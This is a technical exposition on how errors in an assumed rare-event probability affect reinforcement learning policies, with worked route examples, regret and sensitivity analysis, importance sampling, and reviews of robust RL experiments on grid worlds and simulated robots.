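Regret is how much worse a policy does in the true environment than the best available policy. In the standard argument, the agent chooses a policy whose estimated value under the model is at least as high as that of every other policy, including the truly best one. The chosen policy can be worse in reality only if the model overestimates its value, underestimates the best policy's value, or both. So the regret is at most the sum of the two errors. If the model's estimate for every policy is off by at most some amount, the regret is at most twice that amount. Lobel and Parr use this argument to turn their limit on the estimation error into a limit on regret.

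*Amortized Feedback Planning* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to test whether an improvement in a model will carry over to a real system. The improvement is certain to carry over if it is larger than the sum of the errors in evaluating the old and new policies.

The regret reaches the full factor of two only if the model overrates one policy and underrates the other by the maximum amount, while the two look equally good. A single wrong rate can't do this if the event is harmful under every policy, because an agent that underestimates the rate overrates its policies or rates them correctly, but never underrates them. The regret is then at most the difference between the two errors, which is no more than the larger error. This limit doesn't apply to errors about where the danger lies, because a model can make one road look too safe and another too dangerous.

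### Solving the three routes

With a loss of 1,000 per event, the expected cost is 10 + 1,000q for the short road, 12 + 100q for the middle road and 14 for the long road. The short and middle roads have equal expected costs when 900q = 2, or q ≈ 0.0022, and the middle and long roads do when q = 0.02. The short road is therefore best when q is below 0.0022, the middle road when q is between 0.0022 and 0.02, and the long road when q is above 0.02.

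| Road chosen | Regret at q = 0.001 | at q = 0.003 | at q = 0.01 | at q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 0.7 | 7 | 46 |
| Middle | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Long | 3 | 1.7 | 1 | 0 |

A traveller who assumes a probability of 0.001 takes the short road, which appears to cost 1.1 less than the middle road. If the true probability is 0.003, the short road costs 13 on average and the middle road 12.3, so the regret is 0.7. The traveller underestimated the cost of the short road by 2 and that of the middle road by 0.2, and the general argument adds these errors to show that the regret is at most 2.2. The actual regret is smaller because it is the difference between the errors, 1.8, minus the short road's apparent advantage of 1.1.

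A traveller who makes the opposite mistake, assuming 0.003 when the truth is 0.001, takes the middle road and has an expected cost of 12.1 instead of 11, a regret of 1.1. For this threefold error, overestimating the danger produces more regret than underestimating it. But the regret from overestimating never exceeds 4 per trip, the figure for taking the long road when rocks never fall. The regret from underestimating is 46 at a true probability of 0.05 and keeps rising with q.

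Underestimating the probability can also cause more regret than overestimating it. Suppose the agent that might break down permanently can also take safe work with a reward of 0.9 per step, which is worth 90. The risky work is better only if q is below about 0.0011. An agent that assumes 0.001 takes the risky work, and if the true probability is 0.002, it collects 83.47 and has a regret of 6.5. An agent that assumes 0.002 when the true probability is 0.001 takes the safe work and has a regret of only 1. The twofold underestimate causes more than six times as much regret as the twofold overestimate because 0.001 is just below the threshold and 0.002 is well above it.

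### Why small errors often cost nothing

The traveller who assumes 0.001 has no regret until the true probability passes 0.0022. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) explains why for any program that picks the highest-scoring of several actions. If every score is within ε of the truth, the program's regret is at most 2ε. It must therefore choose the best action whenever that action is truly better than the second best by more than 2ε. For the three roads, this guarantees zero regret up to a true probability of about 0.0014. The actual threshold is higher because the errors for the different roads partly cancel.

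As with the switch at 0.031 in the cliff example, the assumed probability matters only for which side of the threshold it falls on. A traveller loses nothing if the assumed and true probabilities both lie between 0.0022 and 0.02, even if one is nine times the other. A traveller who assumes zero has the same regret as one who assumes 0.001.

An error that only just crosses a threshold does little harm. A traveller who assumes 0.0022 when the true probability is 0.0023 takes the wrong road, but the regret is only 0.07 because the two roads are almost equally good at that probability. The regret then grows by 0.9 for each further increase of 0.001 in the true probability. This rate depends on the difference in exposure between the chosen road and the best one.

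Some policies change gradually with the assumed probability instead of switching. Suppose the traveller can pay for protection, and spending x (at least 1) divides the event probability q by x. The expected cost is x + 1,000q/x, which is lowest at x = √(1,000q). If q is 0.01, the best choice is to spend about 3.16, for a total expected cost of about 6.32.

| Error in the assumed probability | Increase in expected cost |
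|---|---|
| 10 percent too high | 0.1 percent |
| 20 percent too high | 0.4 percent |
| Twice the true probability, or half | 6 percent |
| Three times, or a third | 15 percent |
| Ten times, or a tenth | 74 percent |

Every error in the assumed probability adds some cost here, but a small error adds very little. The cost curve is flat at its lowest point, so spending slightly more or less than the best amount adds a cost, called regret, that is roughly proportional to the square of the difference. That difference is roughly proportional to the error in the probability, so doubling a small error roughly quadruples the regret.

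The error in the predicted cost, by contrast, grows in proportion to the error in the assumed probability. If the assumed probability is 10 percent too high, the traveller overestimates the total cost by 0.30 but loses only 0.007 by acting on it. A policy can therefore be nearly optimal even when its cost forecast is badly wrong, and judging the harm by comparing the forecast with experience would exaggerate it.

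An agent on a large grid often falls between these two cases. It has a finite number of policies, so its regret is zero near the correct probability and then rises in connected segments. If many thresholds are close together and each changes the route only slightly, the segments approximate the smooth curve.

### Recent results on imperfect simulators

*Ask to Learn* (2026) extends this analysis to simulators that may be slightly wrong in many places at once. It proves that if the simulator's error η is small enough, it only adds a penalty to the learning guarantee, and that this penalty disappears as η goes to zero. One part of the penalty is H(H + 1)η for a task of H steps, so doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples that part. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, the error grows only in proportion to H, because the total reward can't exceed 1 however long the task lasts. For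 a catastrophe that ends the agent's future rewards, it is usually more realistic to assume, as *Ask to Learn* does, that the total reward can grow with the length of the task.

Other guarantees exclude the cases that matter most here. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) separates errors in the rewards from errors in the dynamics, but it assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and that small differences between states have limited effects. Deterministic dynamics can't include an event that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening at each step. The second assumption fails at the edge of a cliff, where a small difference in position decides whether the agent falls.

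Tasks without discounting, such as the three routes, need an extra condition. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (2026) shows that a policy that reaches the goal in one model also reaches it in another if the two models are close enough. How close they must be depends on the policy's cost. Every step must also have a positive cost, because the possible error grows as the smallest step cost shrinks. If the condition fails, a small error may hide a chance of getting stuck for ever, which makes the true cost infinite.

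When the agent can't observe the state directly, it also uses the model to interpret what it sees, so a wrong event probability may distort both its plan and its belief about whether the event has already happened. *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (2025) proves that, under certain stability conditions, the total loss still has an upper bound that depends on the errors in the model and in the agent's starting belief.

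These mathematical guarantees allow for errors that optimisation may exploit. Training an agent in a simulator selects for the highest simulated value, which favours policies that the simulator overrates. If a designer sets the event probability too low, the most exposed policies are the most overrated. The same error in the rate makes the traveller misjudge the short road by ten times as much as the middle one.

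Dann and colleagues built a learned simulator for each of four simulated control tasks, using a million steps of experience per simulator. They trained a new policy entirely inside each simulator, then ran it in the original task. When the simulators were fitted in the standard way, to data from an agent seeking reward, the policies failed on three of the four tasks. When the researchers instead collected data where the simulator was least accurate, the policies came close to the best possible performance on all four. The experiment didn't isolate an error in the probability of a single event, so it doesn't show how often that error alone would cause a policy to fail.

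Their accuracy tests also show that average error is a poor guide to the error in particular regions. On a pendulum task, the new method had a higher average prediction error than the standard method (0.076 versus 0.055), but a lower error in the regions where the dynamics change sharply (0.081 versus 0.178). The researchers had deliberately given the standard method little data from those regions, so the test shows how the new method performs under conditions that suit it.

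An error can also grow after training. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that drifts away from its simulator over time. For small drifts, the regret of the policy that is best in the simulator is at most proportional to the drift per period, and this bound grows the longer the system runs. If the drift affects only an action the policy never takes, the regret grows with the square of the running time. Suppose the advantage of an unused option over the current one grows by 0.01 every day. The total loss is about 50 after 100 days and about 200 after 200 days. The agent can't detect the change from its own data because it never tries the other option.

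In a simulation of a fleet of vending machines, this mattered little when stocking mistakes were cheap, and no alternative beat the simulator's policy by more than a few percent. When mistakes were expensive and demand shifted at many machines, strategies that tested other actions on a sample of machines did best in most of the simulated scenarios. Similarly, if engineers secure the slope above the short road, a traveller who always takes the long road incurs a cost 4 higher than necessary on every trip, and sees nothing there that would show the short road is now safer.

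## How is a policy's sensitivity to a wrong probability tested?

In the basic test, the tester trains a policy at one assumed probability p, freezes it by switching off all learning, runs it in environments with a range of true probabilities q, and plots the results against q. If the policy kept learning, it would adapt to each q, and the test would partly measure how fast it adapts.

Suppose the traveller from the three routes trains at p = 0.01 and therefore always takes the middle road.

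| True probability q | Cost per trip | Events per 10,000 trips | Best road and its cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 12.01 | 0.1 | Short, 10.1 | 1.91 |
| 0.001 | 12.1 | 1 | Short, 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 13 | 10 | Middle, 13 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 100 | Long, 14 | 8 |

The cost column is misleading by itself. The policy's cost is lowest at q = 0.0001, but it is still 1.91 higher than necessary there. A traveller on the long road has a cost of 14 at every q, which looks perfectly robust on a plot, but at q = 0.001 that is 3 more than necessary on every trip. To tell whether a high cost comes from a bad choice or a dangerous environment, the tester needs the matched policy at each q, which is the policy the same method would have learned with the right probability. Comparing the frozen policy with other algorithms can't replace this, because it may beat all of them and still do much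 worse than the matched policy.

In this example, the matched policy is also the best one available. A flawed learning method, however, may miss the best policy even when p is correct. The tester should then report the gap between the frozen and matched policies separately from the gap between the matched and best policies, because only the first gap comes from the wrong probability.

The plot should show event frequency because two policies with the same average cost can carry very different risks. At q = 0.0022, the short and middle roads both have an average cost of about 12.2 per trip, but rocks hit the traveller ten times as often on the short road.

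### The grid, the training runs and the exploration rate

Small probabilities need a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios. The short road is best for q below 0.0022, a region that takes up about 2 percent of a linear axis from 0 to 0.1 but 45 percent of a logarithmic axis from 0.0001 to 0.1. A linear grid with steps of 0.01 would have only one point in that region, at zero. A logarithmic axis has no zero, so the tester has to run q = 0 separately.

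Varying the true probability q after training is a different experiment from retraining at several values of the assumed probability p. Both can be shown in a table with a row for each p and a column for each q. Each row shows how one fixed policy performs as q changes, and the diagonal, where p equals q, contains the matched policies. Klima and colleagues ran both experiments. In one, they set p equal to the attack probability at every point from 0.001 to 0.2, on logarithmic axes, which gives the diagonal. In the other, they held p at 0.1 and varied the true probability on a linear axis, which gives a single row. They compared that row with standard algorithms but did not report matched policies for it. Filling in the whole table takes one round of training per value of p, which also produces the matched policies.

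Training is random, so each row needs several runs. For the diagonal, Klima and colleagues trained each method for 100,000 episodes, tested it on 50,000 and averaged the results over ten repetitions. If a route takes ten moves and the probability of an attack is 0.001 per move, 50,000 test episodes contain about 500 attacks, enough to measure their frequency to within about 4.5 percent. More test episodes would reduce this error but not the differences between training runs.

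The write-up also has to state the exploration rate, because random moves during training can act like an addition to the event probability p. Klima and colleagues used ε = 0.1 throughout. On a grid with four moves, an agent exploring at that rate picks the worst move by chance 2.5 percent of the time, and Expected SARSA(κ) includes those random moves in its values. The worst move then has a total weight of about 0.026 at p = 0.001 and about 0.035 at p = 0.01, so a tenfold increase in p raises the weight by only a third. A plot of results against p could look flat for this reason alone, and a reader who didn't know ε might conclude that the method is insensitive to errors in p.

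Exploration during the test distorts the results more directly. An agent that walks along a cliff edge with ε = 0.1 steps off at random on 2.5 percent of its moves, which hides the effect of an event with probability 0.001.

### How many trips the test needs

Suppose a rockfall hits one trip in 1,000 on the short road and always wrecks the vehicle. The tester controls the rockfalls but doesn't yet know how the policy copes with them, and wants to estimate the probability of a wreck. If the true probability is P, then after n trips the relative standard error, which is the typical error of the estimate as a fraction of P, is

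√( (1 − P) / (nP) )

For a relative error of 10 percent at P = 0.001, n must be 0.999 / (0.001 × 0.1²) = 99,900 trips.

The tester can instead simulate rockfalls with probability 0.1 and give each wreck an importance weight of 0.001/0.1 = 0.01. Multiplying every observation by the same constant leaves the relative error unchanged, so the formula now applies with P = 0.1, and n is 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.1²) = 900. Both estimates rest on about the same number of wrecks, 100 without reweighting and 90 with it, but reweighting requires 99,000 fewer simulated trips.

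The same 900 trips can be used for every other q on the grid, because only the weight changes. The weight is 0.001 for q = 0.0001 and 0.1 for q = 0.01, and the relative error is 10 percent in both cases. However, all the points share the same sampling error, so a smooth curve is not evidence of accuracy. If the batch happens to contain 99 wrecks instead of 90, the whole curve is 10 percent too high.

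Measuring regret takes more trips than measuring cost because regret is a difference between two noisy averages. At q = 0.001, the middle road costs 1.1 more than the short one. Measuring that difference to within 10 percent by direct simulation takes about 91,000 trips on each road. If rockfalls are simulated with a probability of 0.1 on both roads, about 750 are enough.

### When the weights become unstable

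On a longer trip the event can happen at every step, and the trip's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. With q = 0.001 and a simulated rate of 0.1, a step without an event has a weight of 0.999/0.9 = 1.11, so a 100-step trip without an event has a weight of about 34,000. At that length, 90 percent of real trips have no event, but only about one in 38,000 simulated trips has none, so a batch of 900 simulated trips will almost certainly not include one.

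The table gives the number of 100-step trips needed to estimate the 9.5 percent chance of at least one event with a relative standard error of 10 percent.

| Event probability per step in the simulator | Trips needed |
|---|---|
| 0.001 (direct simulation) | 950 |
| 0.01 | 150 |
| 0.02 | 240 |
| 0.05 | 2,800 |
| 0.1 | 310,000 |

The rate of 0.1 cut the work a hundredfold for a single draw, but here it multiplies the work by more than 300. In this example, a rate that produces about one simulated event per trip works well.

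Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a general rule. The sample must be roughly exp(D), where D is the average logarithm of the weight over outcomes drawn from the real world. For independent events over H steps,

D = H [ q ln(q/p_sim) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p_sim)) ]

Because H multiplies the whole expression, the required sample size grows exponentially with trip length. For q = 0.001 and p_sim = 0.1, exp(D) is about 7 for 20 steps, 21,000 for 100 steps and 450 million for 200 steps. With p_sim = 0.01, it is only about 4 for 200 steps.

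The rule is meant for averages over all outcomes. For the probability of a rare event, Chatterjee and Diaconis apply it to real outcomes in which the event happens. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) sharpens this into an exact condition. The relative error vanishes if and only if the weight of a real outcome in which the event happens, divided by the event's true probability, becomes negligible compared with the number of simulated trials. In direct simulation every weight is 1, so the condition is that the expected number of events grows without limit. Beh and colleagues also find signs that direct simulation may converge faster where both methods converge.

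The figures in the table above come from the variance, which Chatterjee and Diaconis consider a poor guide because sample sizes based on it can be far larger than good accuracy requires. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) gives a case where the mean squared error is infinite but D is finite. Averaging the logarithms of the weights instead reduces the effect of a few very large weights.

Estimating the variance from the simulated trips is even worse, because a batch that misses the important outcomes has a low estimated variance. In the 100-step example with p_sim = 0.1, most batches of 900 trips contain only tiny weights, so they give a wrong answer with a small spread. Checking the average weight catches this case, since the weights should average 1 and in most of these batches they average less than 0.01.

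Frank and colleagues limit the problem by correcting each update with the weight of a single step. Their algorithm can also pass a correction back to states visited earlier. It then multiplies the weights of the steps in between, so a correction passed back many steps again depends on a product of many weights.

Temporal-difference methods can also reduce the data needed, without any weights. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (Cheng and Weare, 2024) studies a version that estimates the transition probabilities from many short runs and then solves the value equations. In its test problem, each move to a neighbouring state has a probability of at least 0.13, but the time to escape from the middle of the chain grows exponentially with the number of states. As the chain grows, direct simulation needs exponentially more data, while the temporal-difference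 method needs only polynomially more because it combines estimates of common steps to evaluate a rare journey. This would help with a vehicle that drifts towards a cliff over many moves. A rockfall that arrives in a single step with probability 0.001 has no common steps to combine, so the tester still has to observe enough rockfalls.

### Derivatives instead of trials

If the tester has the environment's transition probabilities in a table, no trials are necessary. Fixing the policy removes all choices from the MDP and leaves a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with known probabilities. Let x be the list of expected totals from each state, r the rewards and P the table of transition probabilities. Then x = r + Px, and differentiating with respect to a probability q gives

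(I − P) dx/dq = (dP/dq) x

where I is the identity matrix. The tester solves one set of linear equations for x and one more for each uncertain probability.

In *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains*, Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023) give the example of a vehicle that collects a package and delivers it to a warehouse across five types of terrain. Each type has an estimated probability that the vehicle slips and fails to move. The journey takes 25.51 steps on average under the estimated probabilities and 21.62 under the true ones. The derivative of the average number of steps with respect to the slipping probability is largest for terrain 4, at 22.96, so an error of 0.01 in that probability changes the predicted average by about 0.23 steps. The derivative is zero for terrain 3 because the route never crosses it.

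Derivatives describe the effect of small errors, but the error for terrain 1 was large: the estimate was 0.50 and the true value was 0.25. Multiplying each derivative by the error for its terrain and adding the results predicts a total gap of 5.3 steps, while the real gap is 3.9.

A large derivative also doesn't show where to collect more data. Badings and colleagues had 60 samples for terrain 4 and 12 for terrain 1. They replaced each estimate with an interval that shrinks as samples accumulate, and calculated that one more sample would lower the upper bound on travel time by 2.74 steps for terrain 1 and 0.07 for terrain 4.

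Large models may have thousands of uncertain probabilities, so Badings and colleagues also found a way to identify the most influential ones without computing every derivative. On a grid with 80,000 states and 1,000 parameters, solving the chain took 26 seconds, computing all the derivatives took 613 seconds, and finding and computing only the largest took 49 seconds.

The method assumes that changing the parameters never adds or removes a transition. If the model leaves out an event, there is no parameter to vary for it, so the tester must add the event and its effects to the model before measuring the sensitivity to it.

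### How wrong must p be to change the decision?

The derivative of a fixed policy's value with respect to p, the probability of catastrophe, measures how fast that value changes as p changes. Threshold analysis finds how wrong the assumed p must be before another action becomes better, which is often more useful to someone who has to choose. If the threshold is close to the assumed probability, the distance to it is roughly the preferred action's advantage in value over the alternative, divided by the rate at which that advantage shrinks as p moves toward the threshold.

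At p = 0.001, the short road leads the middle road by 1.1. This lead shrinks by 900 per unit of probability, so it vanishes when p rises by about 0.0012, to the threshold of 0.0022. The short road therefore remains the better choice if the true probability is up to 2.2 times the assumed one, or if it is lower than assumed. A traveller who assumes 0.01 and takes the middle road has still chosen correctly if that assumption is up to twofold too low or 4.5-fold too high. Reporting both factors is more informative than calling the policy "robust to small errors".

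In a problem with many states, the action values are seldom linear in p, so the tester has to solve the problem or retrain the agent at several values of p. If the preferred action differs between p = 0.001 and p = 0.01, halving the interval five times on a logarithmic scale locates a switch to within about 7 percent. This search finds only one switch, though the preferred action may change more than once in the interval. With a learned policy, noise between training runs may also make the switch harder to locate.

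### Verifying a policy against bounded changes

The methods so far test chosen values of q, while verification looks for the worst case in a whole range. In *Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems*, Oakley, Oprea and Tripakis (2021) take a fixed policy and a requirement, such as reaching the goal within 200 steps. They let an adversary shift each vulnerable transition probability by at most ε (here a bound on the error, not the exploration rate) and search for the shifts that most reduce the chance of success. The largest possible drop, δ, is the most that the policy's chance of success can fall under any model in the range.

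Across their case studies, Oakley and colleagues found that attacks did more damage when the adversary could create transitions that the original model excludes. On randomly generated 5 × 5 grids with ε = 0.3, an adversary that could add transitions in five states cut the chance of success from above 95 percent to nearly zero, while one limited to existing transitions in three states cut it only to 85 percent. This comparison overstates the effect of new transitions alone because the first adversary could also alter more states.

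Errors at many steps also add up. In a network protocol with ten waiting periods, changing the probabilities in all ten did more harm than changing them in only the first five or the last five. Suppose a 100-step trip has an event probability of 0.001 per step, which gives it a 90.5 percent chance of finishing without the event. Adding 0.002 to the probability in the first 50 steps lowers that chance to 81.9 percent, and adding it in all 100 lowers it to 74.0 percent.

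Using the same absolute error bound for every transition probability works badly for rare events, because adding 0.1 to a probability of 0.001 makes the event about a hundred times as likely. A tester who trusts the assumed probability p of a rare event to within a factor of three should give that transition its own interval, from p/3 to 3p.

Oakley and colleagues searched for the worst attack with a numerical optimiser that improves an attack step by step. The problem generally has several local optima, so the optimiser can stop before it finds the worst attack. Any attack it finds proves that the policy can do that badly, but a worse one may exist. The search also takes longer on larger problems. With 20 uncertain transitions, it took 5 seconds for 25 states and 290 seconds for 225 states.

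### Errors in rate and severity together

One-way sensitivity analysis varies the event's probability while holding the loss at its assumed value, then does the reverse. This can miss errors that matter only in combination. In the three-route example, the traveller's decision depends on the product of the probability and the loss. The middle road is best when this product is between 2.2 and 20. The assumed probability of 0.01 and loss of 1,000 give a product of 10.

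| True probability | True loss | Product | Regret on the middle road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.019 | 1,000 | 19 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1,900 | 19 | 0 |
| 0.019 | 1,900 | 36.1 | 1.61 |

Each one-way test shows no regret for an error of 90 percent. When both errors occur, the long road becomes the better choice and the traveller overpays by 1.61 per trip. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If rockfalls are twice as common as the traveller assumed but half as costly, their probability multiplied by their cost is unchanged, so the decision stays the same.

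A joint analysis evaluates the frozen policy over a grid of rates and severities, often without further simulation. The tester can reweight the recorded trips to cover different rates. If severity is only a number in the reward, the tester can also recalculate each trip's total reward, because a frozen policy acts the same way whatever the loss. If severity changes what happens next, as when a network outage lasts three days instead of 12 hours, the tester has to simulate each severity separately.

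The matched policy must then have both the correct rate and the correct severity. The tester must also decide which combinations are plausible. Heavy rain may make rockfalls both more frequent and larger, so an error about the weather would make both assumptions wrong in the same direction. A grid that treats the two errors as independent would understate the probability of the table's bottom row.

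## What have experiments with wrong models found?

Klima and colleagues deliberately gave their agents a wrong attack rate. They trained each method without attacks, with the assumed attack rate p fixed at 0.1, and then attacked the trained policies at a range of other rates. They used the same numbers of episodes and repetitions as in their test with matching rates.

The experiments used two environments. In Cliff Walking, one agent walks from a start to a goal on the far side of a cliff. In Puddle World, two agents steer a single robot around puddles from the top left corner to the bottom right. One agent can do nothing or move the robot up or down, and the other can do nothing or move it left, right or two squares right. In both environments, an ordinary move has a reward of −1. Stepping into the hazard has a reward of −100 and sends the agent or robot back to the start.

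Klima and colleagues compared the two κ methods with Q-learning, Expected SARSA and plain SARSA, which updates towards the one action the agent takes next instead of averaging over all possible actions. In Puddle World, both κ methods beat all three. In Cliff Walking, they did about as well as SARSA, whose results varied widely between runs. The researchers concluded that the κ methods can learn a more robust strategy even if the designer doesn't know the attack rate accurately.

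The evidence for this is limited. The text describes the tested rates as relatively high and close to 0.1. The experiments did not test a thousandfold error, which is easy to make when estimating the probability of a rare event. Only the rate was wrong, since the attacker behaved exactly as the agents had assumed. The results appear only as curves, without a table of returns.

The competing algorithms also had no information about attacks. Q-learning is the same as Q(κ) with p = 0, so the experiment compares an agent that assumes a rate of 0.1 with one that assumes the event never happens. The results show that assuming a roughly correct rate is better than assuming zero, but not how much the error in the rate reduced performance, because the test didn't include an agent trained at the correct rate.

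### The missing comparison on the cliff grid

The textbook version of Cliff Walking is small enough that this loss can be calculated directly. The grid has four rows and twelve columns, and the cliff fills the bottom row between the start and the goal. Of the three sensible routes, the one along the edge takes 13 moves, the one a row further back takes 15, and the one two rows back takes 17.

Along the cliff's edge, a single takeover by the attacker sends the agent over. One row back, the attacker needs two consecutive takeovers, and two rows back it needs three. Every route also has one unavoidable danger, because the start is next to the cliff.

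The table gives the average cost of an episode if the agent makes no random moves and the attacker always picks the worst action. Each row is the policy that Q(κ) learns at one assumed probability, and each column is a true probability.

| Assumed p | Route learned | Cost at q = 0.001 | at q = 0.01 | at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Edge | 14.2 | 25.4 | 250 |
| 0.01 | One row back | 15.1 | 16.4 | 46 |
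| 0.1 | Two rows back | 17.1 | 18.3 | 36 |

The diagonal shows the matched policies, where the assumed probability equals the true one. An agent that assumes 0.1 when the truth is 0.001 has a penalty about 3 higher per episode than the matched policy. An agent that assumes 0.001 when the truth is 0.1 has a penalty about 214 higher, because it falls more than twice per trip on average and has to start again each time.

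The route along the edge is best when the true probability is below about 0.002, and the route two rows back is best when it is above about 0.045. An agent trained at p = 0.1 therefore takes the same route as one trained at 0.05 or 0.2. If all the tested rates were above 0.045, a wrong p could not have worsened performance on this grid, however good or bad the operator was. Klima and colleagues make a related point when they say that the κ methods didn't stand out in Cliff Walking because the grid has few safe routes with low costs.

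Puddle World is the more informative test because its routes differ more in length and danger, so a wrong p could change more choices. When Klima and colleagues set p there equal to the attack rate, Q(κ) did best over the whole range from 0.001 to 0.2. At 0.001, its path was as short as Q-learning's but further from the puddles.

This extra safety did not lengthen the path. If two paths are equally long, the agent prefers the safer one whenever p is above zero. A hundredfold error in p therefore doesn't change the choice, but p = 0 leaves the agent indifferent between a safe path and a dangerous one.

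### Why the competitors were already careful

Because they explored, the agents went over the edge on 2.5 percent of their moves along it. Unlike Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA include these accidents in their value estimates.

On the textbook grid, the edge stops being the best route once the chance of falling exceeds about 0.2 percent per move. Exploration causes accidents more than ten times as often as that, so even without a model of attacks, SARSA and Expected SARSA should learn to stay at least one row back. At an attack rate of 0.1, this alone would cut the average cost from 250 to 46 or less, and the κ-operator could lower it by only about 10 more. This is probably why the κ methods and SARSA performed alike in Cliff Walking.

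The protection depends on ε, which designers choose for another reason. If ε is below about 0.008, accidents are so rare that the edge becomes the best route again. Designers often reduce exploration towards the end of training, which would gradually remove the caution, whereas an agent with p = 0.1 would keep it.

SARSA was also an unreliable baseline because it learned different paths at different learning rates, which Klima and colleagues attribute partly to its higher variance. An average over ten such runs may combine policies that follow the edge with others that stay well away from it.

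### Attacks that never came

Another experiment in the same paper includes two more wrong models, although Klima and colleagues present it as a general comparison of performance early in training and after convergence. They trained agents with p = 0.1 in three versions of each environment. The first had no disturbances, the second replaced 10 percent of actions with random ones, and the third replaced 10 percent with attacks.

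Only the third version matches the agent's assumption. In the first, the true rate of disturbances is zero. In the second, the agent assumes the right rate but the wrong effect, so on the cliff grid it treats the worst move as four times as likely as it is.

Klima and colleagues measured average return over the first 100 episodes (300 repetitions) and over 100,000 episodes (10 repetitions). The κ methods were ahead in the early episodes, most clearly under attack. Over the long run, they beat Q-learning and SARSA and did at least as well as Expected SARSA. They did not fall behind when they prepared for attacks that never came.

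These returns come from training episodes, in which the agents still made random moves. Those moves caused accidents even in the version without disturbances, so a route away from the hazard was worth its extra length. In a world with neither attacks nor random moves, the route along the edge would give a return of −13 and the route two rows back −17, so the cautious agent's return would be 4 lower per trip. The experiment can't show this loss because the agents never stopped making random moves.

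### Training in a faulty world

Research after 2019 mostly replaced the single attack rate with a set of possible environments. For example, a robust form of Q-learning mixes the value of the worst state in the environment into every target, with a fixed weight R. The agent need not be able to reach that state through its own actions, so the method can represent events such as the rockfall.

In an early experiment, researchers reversed the κ test by training agents in a faulty world and testing them in the correct one. The tasks were Frozen Lake, a 4 × 4 grid with holes in the ice, and Cart-Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. During training, each move had a fixed probability of sending the agent to a random state. The robust learner collected more reward in the correct world than ordinary Q-learning. The gap grew as the researchers raised the probability of these random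 jumps and the weight R.

The usual guarantee doesn't explain this encouraging result. It covers environments formed by adding something bad to the training world. All of these still contain some of the random jumps, but the correct world contains none, so the robust learner did well in an environment outside the set it had prepared for. If the error and the safety margin rise together, the experiment also can't separate their effects.

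The researchers also compared the method with adversarial training, in which a second learner plays the attacker. They used Taxi, a grid task in which the agent picks up and delivers passengers, and sent the agent to the lowest-valued state with a fixed probability. The robust learner did better, and its results varied less between runs. But its update rule assumes this same disturbance, so the test shows how well the method handles the event it expects, at a given rate.

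### Where ordinary learning is better

In tests that start from a correct model and then change it, which policy performs best depends on the size of the change. One test used the recycling robot, a textbook problem in which a robot with a limited battery searches for empty cans. If the robot searches on a low battery and finds nothing, the battery runs out and someone has to carry the robot back.

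The robot trained with a success probability of 0.5. At low battery, ordinary Q-learning chose to search, while robust versions of it chose to wait for someone to bring a can. The researchers then calculated each policy's performance at the worst success probability within x of 0.5. Ordinary Q-learning performed better when x was small, but its performance fell rapidly as x grew, and the robust policies overtook it.

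Some invented numbers show why the lines cross. Suppose a successful search earns 3, a failed one costs 1, and waiting earns 0.6. With success probability a, searching earns 3a − (1 − a) = 4a − 1 on average:

| Success probability | Searching earns | Waiting earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

With the experiment's weight of 0.4 on the worst outcome, a robust learner treats the success probability as 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and waits. Waiting is right if the true probability is below 0.4. If the true probability is between 0.4 and 0.5, the robust learner has prepared for a larger error than the one that occurred, and it earns less than the ordinary learner.

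The same researchers found this pattern in a warehouse that orders stock every month. In training, demand was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 16. In the test, they made two neighbouring values more likely. The robust policies earned less than policies from ordinary learning after small shifts, but more after large ones. One of the larger shifts raised the combined probability of the two values from 12 percent to 34 percent, and the robust policies did better for each pair of values they tried.

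The crossing points don't transfer directly to rare events, because a crossing depends on how much the expected loss changes relative to the advantage of the riskier action. The probabilities in these tests moved by tenths, so a change from 0.001 to 0.003 would be too small to see on that scale. But with a loss of 1,000, that change adds 2 to the expected loss, which is enough to make the traveller's short road worse than the middle one. A test on common events with moderate losses therefore can't show how large an error in a rare event's probability a policy will tolerate.

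### Robots with the wrong mass

Results from small grids may not extend to neural networks and continuous movement. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) tested two kinds of disturbance on simulated robots. In the first, an adversary takes over with a fixed probability and performs the worst action, as in the κ-operator. In the second, the adversary acts at every step but controls only a fixed share of the movement.

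Tessler and colleagues tested the policies against abrupt disturbances and on robots whose mass differed from the one in training. A change in mass is a different kind of error from a disturbance, but they expected the method to help because a heavier robot moves as if something were pushing against it. They report that their methods produced robust policies under both conditions. A margin against one error can therefore help with another if the two have similar effects on the robot.

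They also found that training against an adversary improved performance even when there were no disturbances, which they call surprising. This would be impossible if training always found the best policy for its conditions. The policy trained without disturbances would then be the best one for that case, and a policy trained against an adversary could at most equal it.

The gain must therefore come from the training process. Ordinary training had not found the best policy, and adding the adversary happened to help. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the adversary works as implicit regularisation, keeping the network from fitting its training experience too closely. This complicates a sensitivity test, because the cautious policy can seem to lose nothing, or even to perform better, when it is compared with a policy that is well short of the best one. With the cliff grid's exact values, the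 same caution lowers the return by 4 per trip.

Later work on action robustness keeps the adversary but often drops the event probability. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lets an adversary alter every action by up to a fixed amount. The designer must then assume a maximum strength for the disturbance instead of a probability, and that assumption can also be wrong.

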